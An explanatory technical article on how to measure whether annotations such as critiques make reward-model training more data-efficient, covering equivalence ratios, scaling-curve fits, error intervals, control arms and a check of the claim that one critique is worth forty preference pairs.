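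### Fitting one reference curve

Tracing a full curve for each kind of annotation is wasteful when there are several to compare. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) traces one reference curve and measures each method against it, to test whether mixing general web text into fine-tuning helps a model use a small set of specialised text more efficiently. Using models of 150 million parameters, Kotha and Liang trained a fixed reference method on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million tokens (word fragments) of specialised text and fitted a power law with a floor to the loss on held-out text. Solving the formula for the number of tokens converts any loss into the amount of specialised text the reference method would have needed to reach it. Each new method then needs only one training run, and the ratio of two methods' amounts gives their relative data efficiency. Mixing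 in web text made ordinary fine-tuning up to 1.87 times as efficient in its use of specialised text.

Kotha and Liang tested the new methods with 4 million specialised tokens, but their reference curve runs to 16 times that amount, so none of their estimates needs extrapolation. In a reward-model experiment, the plain curve is the natural reference, and its largest dataset must exceed the largest enriched one by at least the ratio the experimenter hopes to find. For example, confirming a ratio of 10 for 10,000 enriched pairs takes 100,000 plain ones.

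Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula to the saving itself. They trained language models on Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on ordinary text. For a pretrained model that has seen D_F characters of Python, the "effective data transferred", D_T, is the number of additional characters that a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed for the same loss. If n enriched pairs match m plain pairs, D_F corresponds to n and D_T to m − n. When Python data was scarce, they found

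D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The counterpart of the equivalence ratio is (D_F + D_T)/D_F. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by 1.5 but divides the ratio by more than 6, so pretraining saves more characters in total while each character of Python counts for less.

The fit looks good over several orders of magnitude but can be quite inaccurate at a single point. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read D_T off their curves as about 1,000 times D_F, while the formula gives about 475 times.

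The formula broke down when data was plentiful, because small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch and D_T became negative, as on WiC. Hernandez and colleagues warn that where the curves for different amounts of data nearly overlap, small variations in performance can have a large effect on the estimate. They measured loss on a single target, Python, and say it is unclear how far the results carry over to supervised learning, which includes training on preference labels. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the test loss directly instead of converting it into an amount of data. This is safer where curves are flat, but it doesn't show how much data pretraining saves.

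### When a single ratio is enough

Whether the ratio changes with the number of pairs depends on which part of the curve the annotation changes. Take the power law error = E + A n^(−α), with A = 2, α = 0.3 and E = 0.20 for plain pairs. Suppose that an annotation lowers E to 0.15 and changes nothing else, so that the enriched curve is five points higher everywhere. Then n enriched pairs match m plain pairs when

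0.20 + 2 m^(−0.3) = 0.15 + 2 n^(−0.3),

which gives

m = (n^(−0.3) − 0.025)^(−1/0.3).

For 5,000 enriched pairs, n^(−0.3) is 0.0777. Subtracting 0.025 leaves 0.0527, which corresponds to about 18,200 plain pairs and a ratio of 3.6. For 50,000 enriched pairs, the subtraction leaves 0.0139, which corresponds to 1.54 million plain pairs and a ratio of 31. At about 219,000 enriched pairs, the subtraction leaves zero because accuracy with enriched pairs has reached 80%, the ceiling of the plain curve. Beyond that point the ratio is undefined.

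If a second annotation instead leaves E at 0.20 and lowers A from 2 to 1.36, the ratio is (2/1.36)^(1/0.3), or 3.6, at every number of pairs. At 5,000 pairs, this annotation gives an accuracy of 69.4% and the first gives 69.5%, so a researcher could not tell them apart from an experiment at that size alone. At 50,000 pairs, the first annotation's ratio is 31, compared with 3.6 for the second.

The height of the gap is a poor guide to the ratio. When the annotation lowers E, the gap stays at five points while the ratio climbs. When it lowers A, the gap shrinks from 5.0 points at 5,000 pairs to 2.5 at 50,000, although the annotation still multiplies the data by the same factor. Meta reported that the margin in its loss brought diminishing improvements as the data grew. This may describe a shrinking gap of the same kind, so it does not show that the ratio fell.

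When an annotation changes the exponent α, the ratio of plain pairs to the enriched pairs that match them changes more slowly with dataset size. Raising α from 0.30 to 0.33 makes n enriched pairs worth n^1.1 plain ones, so the ratio is 2.3 at 5,000 enriched pairs and 3.0 at 50,000.

Pharmacologists face the same problem when they express the strength of one drug as a multiple of another's. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains that the ratio of equally effective doses is constant only if the two dose-effect curves differ only by a rescaling of the dose axis, which requires the same maximal effect and the same steepness. It calls this a "central but rare case". In the analysis for *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, statisticians checked that the upper limit, range and slope of two curves agreed within set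 bounds before they refit both curves with shared values for these parameters and estimated a single relative potency.

The same check works for scaling curves. It compares a fit with separate parameters for the plain and enriched curves to a fit where they share E and α and differ only in A. If the shared fit describes both curves about as well, one ratio may be enough. With five or six tested sizes per curve, this is a weak test, because curves with quite different ceilings can pass it. If the shared fit fails, every ratio has to be reported with the size or accuracy at which it holds. *Data-Driven Method to Estimate Nonlinear Chemical Equivalence* likewise requires a linear exchange rate for chemical equivalents to refer to a specific concentration.

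### When the plain curve ends too early

Suppose the annotation lowers E to 0.15, as in the first example, and the experimenter has only 100,000 plain pairs. The last column of the table shows the ratios the experimenter could report.

| Enriched pairs | Accuracy | Plain pairs needed | True ratio | Ratio the experiment can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.8% | 2,090 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 69.5% | 18,200 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
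| 10,000 | 72.4% | 53,800 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20,000 | 74.8% | 186,000 | 9.3 | more than 5 |
| 50,000 | 77.2% | 1.54 million | 31 | more than 2 |
| 100,000 | 78.7% | 18.3 million | 183 | more than 1 |
| 300,000 | 80.5% | no number is enough | none | more than 0.3 |

From 20,000 enriched pairs on, the experiment gives only a lower bound, equal to the largest number of plain pairs tested divided by the number of enriched pairs. This bound falls as enriched pairs are added, while the true ratio rises. Plotting the last column without the words "more than" would therefore wrongly suggest that the annotation loses its value with scale.

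Averaging the column has a similar effect. A median is safer, as long as the bounds are all above it. In the last column, the true values behind the bounds "more than 1" and "more than 2" could fall on either side of any median, so the only accurate summary is the three measured ratios and their range.

The lower end of the band can produce bounds too. If the smallest enriched set has 1,000 pairs and already reaches 60%, and it takes 1,200 plain pairs to reach 56%, then the ratio at 56% is more than 1.2.

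Published work contains both kinds of figure. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, Le Scao and Rush's classifier head never did better than always giving the most common answer. The two curves had almost no accuracies in common, so they used the full range of the data and marked the result as a lower bound. More generally, they assumed that the two curves would eventually meet with enough data. In the example above, that would mean E stays the same.

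In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the predictions of several models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text gave better results than ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens. They report a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The true factor may be higher, because the averaged models beat the full-data run instead of matching it.

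Kim and colleagues' main result, that their best method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one, relies on extrapolation. They used fitted curves to estimate the loss their method would approach as the size and number of models grew, and no trained model has reached that loss. For one of their simpler methods, the estimated limit varied by up to 0.02 in loss across three seeds. An experimenter can likewise use a formula to extend a plain reward-model curve that ends too early, but such extrapolations can disagree widely, so a lower bound is more trustworthy, though less informative.

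### Three different numbers for one experiment

The equivalence ratio m/n compares whole training sets. The number of plain pairs each annotation replaces, on average, is (m − n) divided by the number of annotations. The value of the next annotation depends on how quickly m grows with n. For the annotation that lowers E, with one rationale per pair, the three measures are as follows.

| | 1,000 enriched pairs | 5,000 | 50,000 |
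|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence ratio, m/n | 2.1 | 3.6 | 31 |
| Plain pairs replaced per annotation, (m − n)/n | 1.1 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Plain pairs matched by one more enriched pair | 2.6 | 5.4 | 86 |

The second row depends on what counts as one annotation. If each pair came with two critiques, one per response, the 5,000 pairs would have 10,000 critiques, and each critique would replace only 1.3 plain pairs. A claim such as "one critique is worth forty pairs" could refer to any of the three rows, and each would imply a very different ratio m/n.

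The last row is the slope of the enriched curve at n divided by the slope of the plain curve at m, where the two curves have the same accuracy. In this example it equals (m/n)^1.3. This ratio counts the additional pair itself, so at 5,000 pairs the annotation contributes about 4.4 of the 5.4. If an annotation lowered only A, the next enriched pair would be worth as much as the average one, and the last row would equal the first.

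The enriched curve's slope at 5,000 pairs has to be compared with the plain curve's slope at 18,200. *Efficiency Metrics for Data-Driven Models* (2019) defines data efficiency as the gain in score per additional training sample. If both slopes were measured at 5,000 pairs, the annotation would seem to add nothing by this definition, because the two curves in the example differ by a constant five points and so gain the same accuracy from one more pair.

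Someone who already has 50,000 plain pairs can't use any of the three numbers to decide whether to annotate one more of them. That decision requires a different experiment, which keeps the number of pairs fixed and raises the share with annotations. The first thousand rationales in such a set may well help more than the last thousand.

### How errors in accuracy become errors in the ratio

A straight line on the logarithmic axis gives the simplest conversion. If plain accuracy rises by s points per doubling, making up a gap of g points takes g/s doublings, so

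ratio = 2^(g/s).

| Gap in accuracy | 0.5 points per doubling | 1.1 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 points | 16 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 points | 64 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 23 | 5.7 |

The middle column uses the slope that Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries. A very large ratio may mean that the annotation is very useful or that the plain curve was nearly flat over the relevant range.

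The gap is in the exponent, so an error of a fixed number of points multiplies or divides the ratio by a fixed factor. If each model has an accuracy of about 75% on 2,985 test pairs, the size of RewardBench, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.79 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.12 points, and its 95% interval extends about 2.2 points either way. At 1.1 points per doubling, that is two doublings, or a factor of 4 in each direction. A measured gap of three points would give a ratio of 6.6, with an interval from 1.7 to 26. With a gap of two points, the interval would include ratios below 1.

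Testing both models on the same pairs usually narrows this interval, because they get many of the same pairs right and wrong. The difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs that exactly one model gets right. If the models' errors were independent, these would make up 37.5% of the test set. If they make up only 15%, the interval shrinks to 1.4 points either way. Researchers can easily compute this narrower interval from the two models' judgments on each pair, but not from two published accuracies alone.

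If accuracy also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point, comparing one run with another adds 1.4 points of error to that from the test set. The two sources together give an error of about 2.0 points either way, or a factor of 3.4. Averaging four runs on each side lowers the factor to 2.7. More runs cannot lower it below 2.4, because the error from the test set remains.

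Uncertainty about the slope matters more as the gap widens. Suppose the estimated slope is 1.1 points per doubling with a standard error of 0.22, which is realistic for four tested sizes. The 95% interval for the slope is then 0.67 to 1.53, so the ratio for a three-point gap could be anywhere from 3.9 to 22, even if the gap itself were measured without error.

Errors in measured accuracy change the ratio even more when the curve bends. In the example where the annotation lowers E, an error of one point in the enriched accuracy at 5,000 pairs moves the ratio from 3.6 to 2.7 or 5.1. At 50,000 pairs, the same error moves it from 31 to 11 or 135, because the plain curve is so close to its ceiling. The straight-line formula underestimates the ratio there. The plain curve gains about 1.5 points from the next doubling, and with that slope the formula converts the five-point gap into a ratio of about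 11 rather than 31.

With real data, resampling is the easiest way to combine all these errors. In each of a thousand repetitions, a computer draws a new sample of test pairs and of training runs from the existing ones, with replacement, and recomputes both curves and the ratio. Repetitions in which the curves don't cross should count as ratios above the tested range, because leaving them out would remove the highest values and make the interval too narrow.

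Intervals from this kind of resampling can be very wide. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, computed them for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to detect things such as harmful replies. Probes train on far fewer examples than reward models, but their curves pose the same statistical problem. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, with eight random draws at most of the sizes, and fitted a four-parameter S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the half-gain size, the number of conversations at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. Of 424 curves that rose noticeably, 143 had a 95% interval for the half-gain size that spanned more than a factor of ten. Among the 99 curves still climbing at the largest size, 47 had an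 interval that wide.

The ratio of two half-gain sizes is also an unreliable estimate of the equivalence ratio. Each half-gain size depends on its own curve's starting level and ceiling, so the two sizes can correspond to different accuracies. For example, an annotation that raised the whole curve by five points would leave the half-gain size unchanged, so the ratio of the two sizes would be 1.

Checkervarty divides one half-gain size by another to estimate how many conversations of mixed kinds it takes to match one conversation of the kind in the test set. For probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction, the median was 5.3, but individual values ran from 1.1 to 266, and a single value could be uncertain by a factor of ten. Checkervarty therefore relies on medians over many comparisons. A reward-model study with one plain curve and one enriched curve has only one comparison,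 so it has no such median to rely on.

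## Designing a comparison that isolates the annotation

An equivalence ratio shows how much data the annotations saved, but not why. The model may have learned from them what makes an answer good, but it may also have picked up the opinions of whoever wrote them, benefited from corrected labels or simply trained for longer. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters add control arms, versions of the experiment that keep a suspected cause but remove the annotation's content.

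A control arm doesn't need a full scaling curve. An experimenter can train it at one number of pairs and use the plain curve to find how many plain pairs give the same accuracy, as Kotha and Liang did with their reference curve. Suppose 5,000 enriched pairs match 30,000 plain ones, while the same 5,000 pairs in a control arm match 15,000. The ratios are 6 and 3, so the content of the annotation accounts for at most a factor of 2.

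### The annotating model's own preferences

A language model that writes critiques also judges the answers, so a reward model trained with those critiques in effect also gets labels from a second annotator, which may have more knowledge than the first. This possibility affects how to interpret Ye and colleagues' claim that one critique is worth forty pairs.

The most direct control is to ask the annotating model which answer is better and train a plain reward model on its choices. If this reward model does as well as the one enriched with critiques, the critiques were no more useful than a one-word verdict. The enriched model also has the human labels, so a fairer control is to train the plain model on both the human's and the annotating model's label for each pair.

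The annotating model's own score as a judge on the held-out pairs is another useful baseline, and measuring it requires no training. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, Liu and colleagues list 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, while their best reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs reached 80.0%. Critiques from o3-mini could therefore have given even that reward model new information about such pairs. But a low score for the annotator doesn't rule out a leak, because a reward model can average out its annotator's random errors.

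Labels from a language model don't always help. Liu and colleagues took a reward model trained on a small filtered set and added a random sample of unverified pairs, curated in several ways. When language models curated the pairs alone, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which the researchers say may be random variation. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that humans had verified raised the score by 0.9 points over what they achieved alone. The human annotators could consult search engines and language models, so the experiment compares curation with and without human judgment, not humans against language models. Stronger language models might have done better.

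The 0.9 points matter for the design of the relabelling arm. If the annotating model received human-verified examples when it wrote its critiques, it should receive the same examples when it chooses labels. Otherwise the control is too weak, and any gain from the examples will look like a gain from the critiques.

### Reasoning at test time

In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much accuracy a model can gain from reasoning without extra annotation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on ordinary preference labels to give an immediate one-word verdict, write a short reflection and then give a final verdict. They tested the model with and without the reflection.

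| Accuracy (%) | Immediate verdict | After reflection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5 | 92.8 | 2.3 |
| RM-Bench | 74.8 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 | 71.6 | 6.4 |

At 1.1 points per doubling, a gain of 9.4 points would give an equivalence ratio of more than 300, even though no one added any annotations. That slope comes from a different test, so the ratio only illustrates what can happen when one model reasons at test time and the other does not. The comparison may also somewhat overstate the benefit of reflection, because the reinforcement-learning stage of training rewarded only the final verdict.

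Experimenters can withhold the annotation at test time or give the plain model an equal chance to reason. If they withhold it, a model that has always seen a critique after each answer may do badly just because the format is unfamiliar. Leaving out the critiques for a random half of the training pairs avoids this, since the model learns to score answers with or without them.

A reward model that only outputs a number can't reason in words, so the equal-reasoning arm needs a model that writes before it judges but trains only on labels, like the one in *CAMEL*. It should write about as many words as the critiques contain. When Zhu and colleagues allowed reflection only on pairs where the immediate verdict was uncertain, RM-Bench accuracy was 81.9%, so about three quarters of the gain from reflection came from those pairs. A model trained only on labels might therefore close most of the gap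 with little extra text.

### Cleaner labels

Annotators who have to give a reason may read more carefully and choose better. A model that writes annotations may also contradict a wrong label. In both cases the annotation helps by making the labels more accurate, and the experimenter could have bought more accurate labels directly.

How much cleaning can achieve depends on the flip rate ε, the share of labels that are the wrong way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the cost of random flips. They work mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but extend their loss to reward models. If L is the usual loss for the observed order and L′ the loss for the reverse order, the corrected loss is

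((1 − ε) L − ε L′) / (1 − 2ε).

For the Rome pair, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, L is 0.37 and L′ is 1.17. With ε = 0.25, the corrected loss is −0.03 if the label is right and 1.57 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, these average to 0.37, which is the loss for the true label. The correction removes the bias from the flips but makes individual losses vary more widely.

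That variation has to average out over more pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep this bound the same as without noise, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². Equivalently, n noisy labels carry roughly the information of (1 − 2ε)² n clean ones.

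If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which equals (1 + (1 − 2ε)²)/2. The agreement rate therefore determines how much extra data is needed to offset the noise.

| Flip rate | Agreement between two annotators | Clean pairs equivalent to 1,000 noisy ones | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 810 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 640 | 1.6 |
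| 0.20 | 68% | 360 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 250 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 52% | 40 | 25 |

The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' news test agreed 66.9% of the time, which would imply that label noise raises the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 3. Perfect cleaning could then produce an equivalence ratio of 3 by itself, though in practice it would achieve less, because some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. By the same formula, cleaning could explain a ratio of 40 only if annotators agreed about 51% of the time, barely more than chance.

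The formula is only a rough guide because it compares two upper bounds and assumes that flips are random and that the learner knows their rate. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is exact only for close calls. If clean labels would favour A nine times out of ten, a flip rate of 0.25 reduces the information about the score difference by a factor of about 9 instead of 4. Even so, a ratio of 40 would require agreement of only about 52%.

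An experiment with generated film reviews shows how label noise affects an actual reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs and scored the resulting policy from 0 to 1 by how positive its reviews were. With clean labels the policy scored 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped it scored 0.78, and the corrected loss raised that to 0.94. By the formula, those 10,000 pairs were worth only 400 clean ones, which was apparently nearly enough for such an easy task. The corrected loss needs no extra annotation, so it is a simple control to add.

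The basic control for human annotations requires no extra labels. Both arms should use the labels from the people who wrote the annotations, with the text removed for the plain arm. If writing annotations makes people read more carefully and label more accurately, this helps both arms. A separate arm with repeated labels shows how much the same effort would help if it went into labeling each pair several times instead. At a flip rate of 0.25, the majority of three independent labels is wrong 15.6% of the time, which makes each pair worth about 1.9 pairs with a single label.

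Randomly flipped labels divide the effective number of pairs by the same factor at every dataset size, so correcting them shifts the learning curve sideways by a constant ratio. If the ratio rises with the number of pairs, correcting random flips can't fully explain the annotation's benefit. Unlike correcting random flips, correcting an error that all annotators share can also raise the level at which the curve flattens.

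### Information available only in training

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, give a theory of how an annotation could speed up learning even though the trained model never sees it again. In this setting, which they call learning using privileged information, a teacher supplies explanations, comments or comparisons alongside the training examples, and the learner must then classify new examples without them. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that learns to recognise cancer in biopsy images and, during training, also has an oncologist's report on each image.

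The possible gain is large. With n examples, a learner's excess error over the best available rule typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n on hard problems, where even that rule makes mistakes, and 1/n on easy problems, where it makes none. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples at the fast rate give the same excess error as a million at the slow rate. The equivalence ratio would then be 1,000, and it would grow with the dataset.

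Privileged information can speed up learning from the slow rate to the fast one by identifying the examples that the best rule gets wrong. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, start from an imaginary oracle that reveals the best rule's loss on every training example. The learner then stops trying to fit examples that can't be fitted, and it learns at the rate 1/n. They then replace the oracle with a "correcting function", which estimates these losses from the teacher's information. Their guarantee requires that some available correcting function reproduces the best rule's losses exactly, and that the learner can find it quickly. To show that these conditions can hold, they construct a small artificial problem in which learning is slow without privileged information and fast with it.

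For preference data, this means that the ideal annotation shows which labels are unreliable. A note that the annotator was guessing would do this better than a well-written explanation of why Rome is further north than New York. A strength rating might also do it, since an annotator who chooses "slightly better" is less likely to agree with others. This mechanism is close to label cleaning, so an experiment that finds a gain from cleaning doesn't necessarily refute the theory.

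*On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) identifies an error in the earlier proof and derives a stricter condition. A worst-case guarantee can improve on ordinary learning only if the functions of the privileged information have a similar or smaller capacity than the functions of the ordinary input. Capacity is roughly how many examples a class of functions can label in every possible way. A tick-box list of reasons has a small capacity, while free-text critiques can have a very large one. This theory gives no reason to expect critiques to work, though they may still do so in practice.

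Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe two ways to use explanations: correcting which examples the learner treats as similar, and transferring the teacher's knowledge directly. Lopez-Paz and colleagues carry out the transfer by training a teacher model on the privileged information alone, using it to assign a probability to each possible label, and training the final model, the student, on a mixture of these probabilities and the original labels. They expect this to help if the teacher model is simple, approximates the truth better than the student can, and produces probabilities that the student learns from faster than from ordinary labels. They also expect the benefit to be greatest when data are scarce, which would make the equivalence ratio fall as the dataset grows.

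A useful control for reward models is to train a small model to predict the preference from the critiques, then give only its probabilities to the plain reward model. If the plain model then performs as well as the one trained with critiques, the critiques were useful as a measure of confidence and their wording was unnecessary.

Experiments give little support to the optimistic version of the theory. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) found that apparent improvements from existing methods often came from anomalies in the datasets or changes to the model's design. In their own experiments across many domains, leading methods failed to transfer knowledge effectively from the privileged information. They didn't study written critiques of chatbot answers, but their finding about model design is a good reason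 to give the plain and enriched models the same architecture.

### Text that helps whatever it says

Adding a critique makes each training example longer, and training the network to predict one may add an output and a loss. These changes can affect accuracy regardless of the critique's content. The usual control is to shuffle the annotations, so that the Rome pair might come with a critique of a poem. Length, vocabulary and computation stay the same on average, but the annotation no longer gives information about its pair. Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words with first names for the same purpose.

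There are two ways to shuffle critiques. Shuffling them across all answers breaks the link between each critique and its answer in both content and tone. Shuffling them separately within the preferred and rejected answers breaks only the link in content, because praise stays with preferred answers and criticism with rejected ones. A gain that survives only the second shuffle comes from tone, which restates the preference label. If the model receives critiques as input at test time, the second shuffle also reveals which answer was preferred.

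A shuffled arm can do worse than a plain one because irrelevant text distracts the model. Measuring the annotation's benefit against the shuffled arm would then overstate it. The plain arm should remain the baseline, and the shuffled arm should serve only to test whether meaningless text can produce the same gain.

### Steps, tuning and random seeds

With a batch of 256 pairs, one pass over 5,000 pairs takes about 20 optimisation steps, and one pass over 40,000 takes about 156. If 20 steps are too few, the plain curve is too low at small dataset sizes, which distorts the ratio. An enriched arm with a second loss can be less affected, because each step provides more training signal.

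Liu and colleagues used batches of 256 in their early experiments and 10,240 in their final runs, with a different learning-rate schedule, and saw no change in final performance. One pass over 26 million pairs takes about 100,000 steps at the smaller batch size and 2,500 at the larger, so the number of steps evidently matters little when there are thousands of them. This result doesn't extend to the small end of a curve, where 5,000 pairs wouldn't fill a single batch of 10,240.

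The learning rate and the number of passes have to be tuned separately at each dataset size, with the same number of attempts for each arm, on pairs outside the test set. Unequal tuning can create a gap by itself. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of eight equally good settings will look about 0.7 points better than a typical one. At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, a researcher who tuned only the enriched arm, and chose the settings by test accuracy, would find a ratio of about 1.6 even if the annotation were useless.

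Variation between seeds also determines how small a gap an experiment can detect. With the same standard deviation of half a point, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap takes about 17 runs per arm, and a one-point gap takes about six. These figures leave out test-set error. Training both arms on the same draws of pairs reduces the number of runs needed, because a lucky draw then helps both arms.

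The half-point figure is a rough assumption, because the Skywork team's spread of 0.6 points combines the effect of the seed with the effect of the pairs. An experimenter can measure the variation directly by first training the plain arm several times at the smallest and largest sizes.

### Prompts in both training and test sets

Preference datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues, for instance, generated four reviews for each prompt, which gives six possible pairs. If someone held out a sixth of such pairs at random, only about 1 test pair in 8,000 would have a prompt that didn't also appear in the training set, and most test pairs would share an answer with a training pair.

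When the same prompts appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rises in both arms, but probably more in the one with annotations. For example, a rationale that mentions Rome's latitude helps with every other pair of answers to the same question, whereas a plain label leaves the model to work out the right answer itself. A rubric applies even more directly to those other pairs. The remedy is to split the data by prompt before forming pairs and to remove near-duplicate prompts that appear on both sides of the split. Outside benchmarks need the same check, since large datasets gathered from public sources may contain their prompts.

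### Synthesised pairs as a rival use of the budget

An annotating model could, for example, generate new answers to existing prompts and label them instead of writing critiques. An annotation should therefore also improve the reward model more than the synthetic pairs that could be produced with the same budget.

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) propose LENS, which creates synthetic preference pairs without generating text. They start with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and use a language model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network learns to compress the embeddings while keeping preferred and rejected answers apart. They add a little random noise to the compressed versions, expand them again and combine the results into new pairs. They then train a small reward model on the original and synthetic embeddings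 together.

The experiment compared LENS with the conventional approach, in which a language model writes new answers and an existing reward model ranks them. In the test, each trained reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and a separate "gold" reward model scored its choice. The table shows the results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Average gold score | Original 1,000 pairs | 2× data | 4× data | 8× data |
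|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers as text, full training | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Random embeddings from a bell curve | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

LENS at double the data came close to text synthesis at eight times the data, and generating the eightfold set took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 with text synthesis. The bottom two rows show that extra training examples don't always help and can do serious harm, which is also why a shuffled arm makes a poor baseline. Tao and colleagues report the spread over three runs only for their own method, and it grows from 0.04 at double the data to 0.12 at eight times.

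These scores can't be converted into an equivalence ratio, because the test measures the quality of chosen answers instead of accuracy on held-out pairs. The test also depends on another reward model's judgments. Still, LENS has no source of human judgment beyond the original 1,000 labels. If it raised accuracy as much as a critique did, the critique's advantage could come from better use of existing labels rather than new information about the answers. In the conventional approach, the existing reward model adds its own preference information, so that arm has the same leak as relabelling.

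### The arms of a fair comparison

| Arm or precaution | Rival explanation | Result that counts against it | Minimum set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating model relabels the plain pairs | Its preferences leaked in | Accuracy stays well below the enriched arm | Yes, if a model wrote the annotations |
| Annotating model judges the test pairs alone | Its preferences leaked in | It does no better than the plain model (weak evidence) | Yes, if a model wrote the annotations |
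| Enriched model tested without annotations | Text at test does the work | It keeps its lead over the plain model | Yes |
| Plain model reasons at equal length | Reasoning at test does the work | It stays below the enriched model | Only if the enriched model reads or writes text at test |
| Same pairs and labels, annotation removed | Annotators chose more carefully | The enriched arm keeps its lead | Yes, as the plain arm |
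| Repeated, filtered or noise-corrected labels | The annotation cleans labels | Accuracy stays below the enriched arm | No |
| Annotations shuffled across pairs | Any added text or output helps | Accuracy is no higher than in the plain arm | Yes |
| Separate tuning at each size, several seeds | Unequal training, or luck | The gap remains | Yes |
| Data divided by prompt | Shared prompts | The gap remains | Yes |
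| Synthesised pairs at equal cost | Any use of the budget helps | Accuracy stays below the enriched arm | No |

Besides the plain and enriched curves, the minimum set needs only training runs on the relabelled pairs and on the shuffled pairs, and each can use a single dataset size. Repeated labels and synthesised pairs are less urgent because they mostly test whether buying something else would have been better. The relabelling runs also detect much of the cleaning that an annotating model does. Human annotations involve no such model, so the best substitute for relabelling is a second set of human labels on a sample of the pairs.

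## Checking the claim that one critique is worth forty pairs

The forty-pairs claim comes from a paper by Ye and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Cohere and the University of Oxford. They posted it in May 2024, revised it that October, and published it in April 2025. They write in the introduction that a high-quality critique is "roughly equivalent to 40 vanilla preference pairs", but in the conclusion that a preference pair enriched with critiques can be as valuable as 40 plain ones. Each enriched pair has two critiques, one per response, so a critique is worth about half as much under the second wording.

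### The experiment

The annotating model writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct each response is, without access to the other response or the human label. The enriched reward model receives these critiques in both training and testing, while the plain one receives none. Both reward models use a margin in the loss for stronger preferences.

The basic training set has 5,000 pairs of responses from multi-turn conversations with a chatbot. An earlier model generated the responses, and one person labelled each pair. Annotators could not declare a tie. They rated the winner only "slightly better" in 86.6% of pairs and "significantly better" in 0.8%. Labels on such close calls are probably noisy, so reaching a given accuracy may take many of them. The same critiques might replace fewer plain pairs if the preferences were clearer.

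Six language models, from LLaMA2-7B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, served as annotators. The reward models started from three checkpoints: the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model, a 35-billion-parameter Cohere base model (Command-35B), and Command R, which Cohere made by fine-tuning Command-35B, partly on a large amount of preference data.

The main test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Ye and colleagues weight the four sections equally, following *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The second test was PandaLM, with 762 prompts that three people labelled independently.

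For the scaling curves, the researchers trained Command-35B on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 plain pairs. They repeated this with critiques from Command R+, a Cohere model with 103 billion parameters. They compared the other annotating models with the plain curve at 5,000 pairs only.

### Where the forty comes from

For each model that wrote critiques, Ye and colleagues drew a horizontal line at the accuracy reached with 5,000 pairs and that model's critiques, then noted where the curve for training without critiques reached the line. The averages below are unweighted means of their four section scores, and the last two columns are derived from the crossing points they noted.

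| Critiques on 5,000 pairs | RewardBench average (%) | Plain pairs matched | Equivalence ratio | Plain pairs replaced per critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 5,000 | 1 | none |
| Command R | 59.2 | about 62,000 | 12 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 59.2 | about 62,000 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Command R+ | 61.4 | about 90,000 | 18 | 8.5 |
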